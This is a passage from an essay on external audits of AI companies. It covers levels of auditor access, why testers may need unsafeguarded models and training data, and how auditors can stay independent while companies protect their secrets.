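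Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly for deeper access, and define four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach level 1. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. The comparison is fair, though many of the paper's authors work for organizations that test or audit AI and so have a professional interest in deeper access.

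Bucknall and colleagues give more specific reasons. Testers need a version without safeguards to find the most a model can do. They may also need the training data to tell whether the model worked out an answer or had seen it before. GPT-4, for example, impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, but its training data may have included many drawings of similar animals. A company could let testers ask whether a particular item was in the data without showing them the rest. That would help them check one suspicious answer, but not find harmful material they hadn't thought to ask about.

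Hiding the test from the company may also limit what the auditors find. After an early audit by METR, then known as ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could instead give the auditors more information about the model. That would keep the test independent, but the company would have to reveal more of its secrets. They also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' material and passes on only what each needs, though this would add another organization that could leak.
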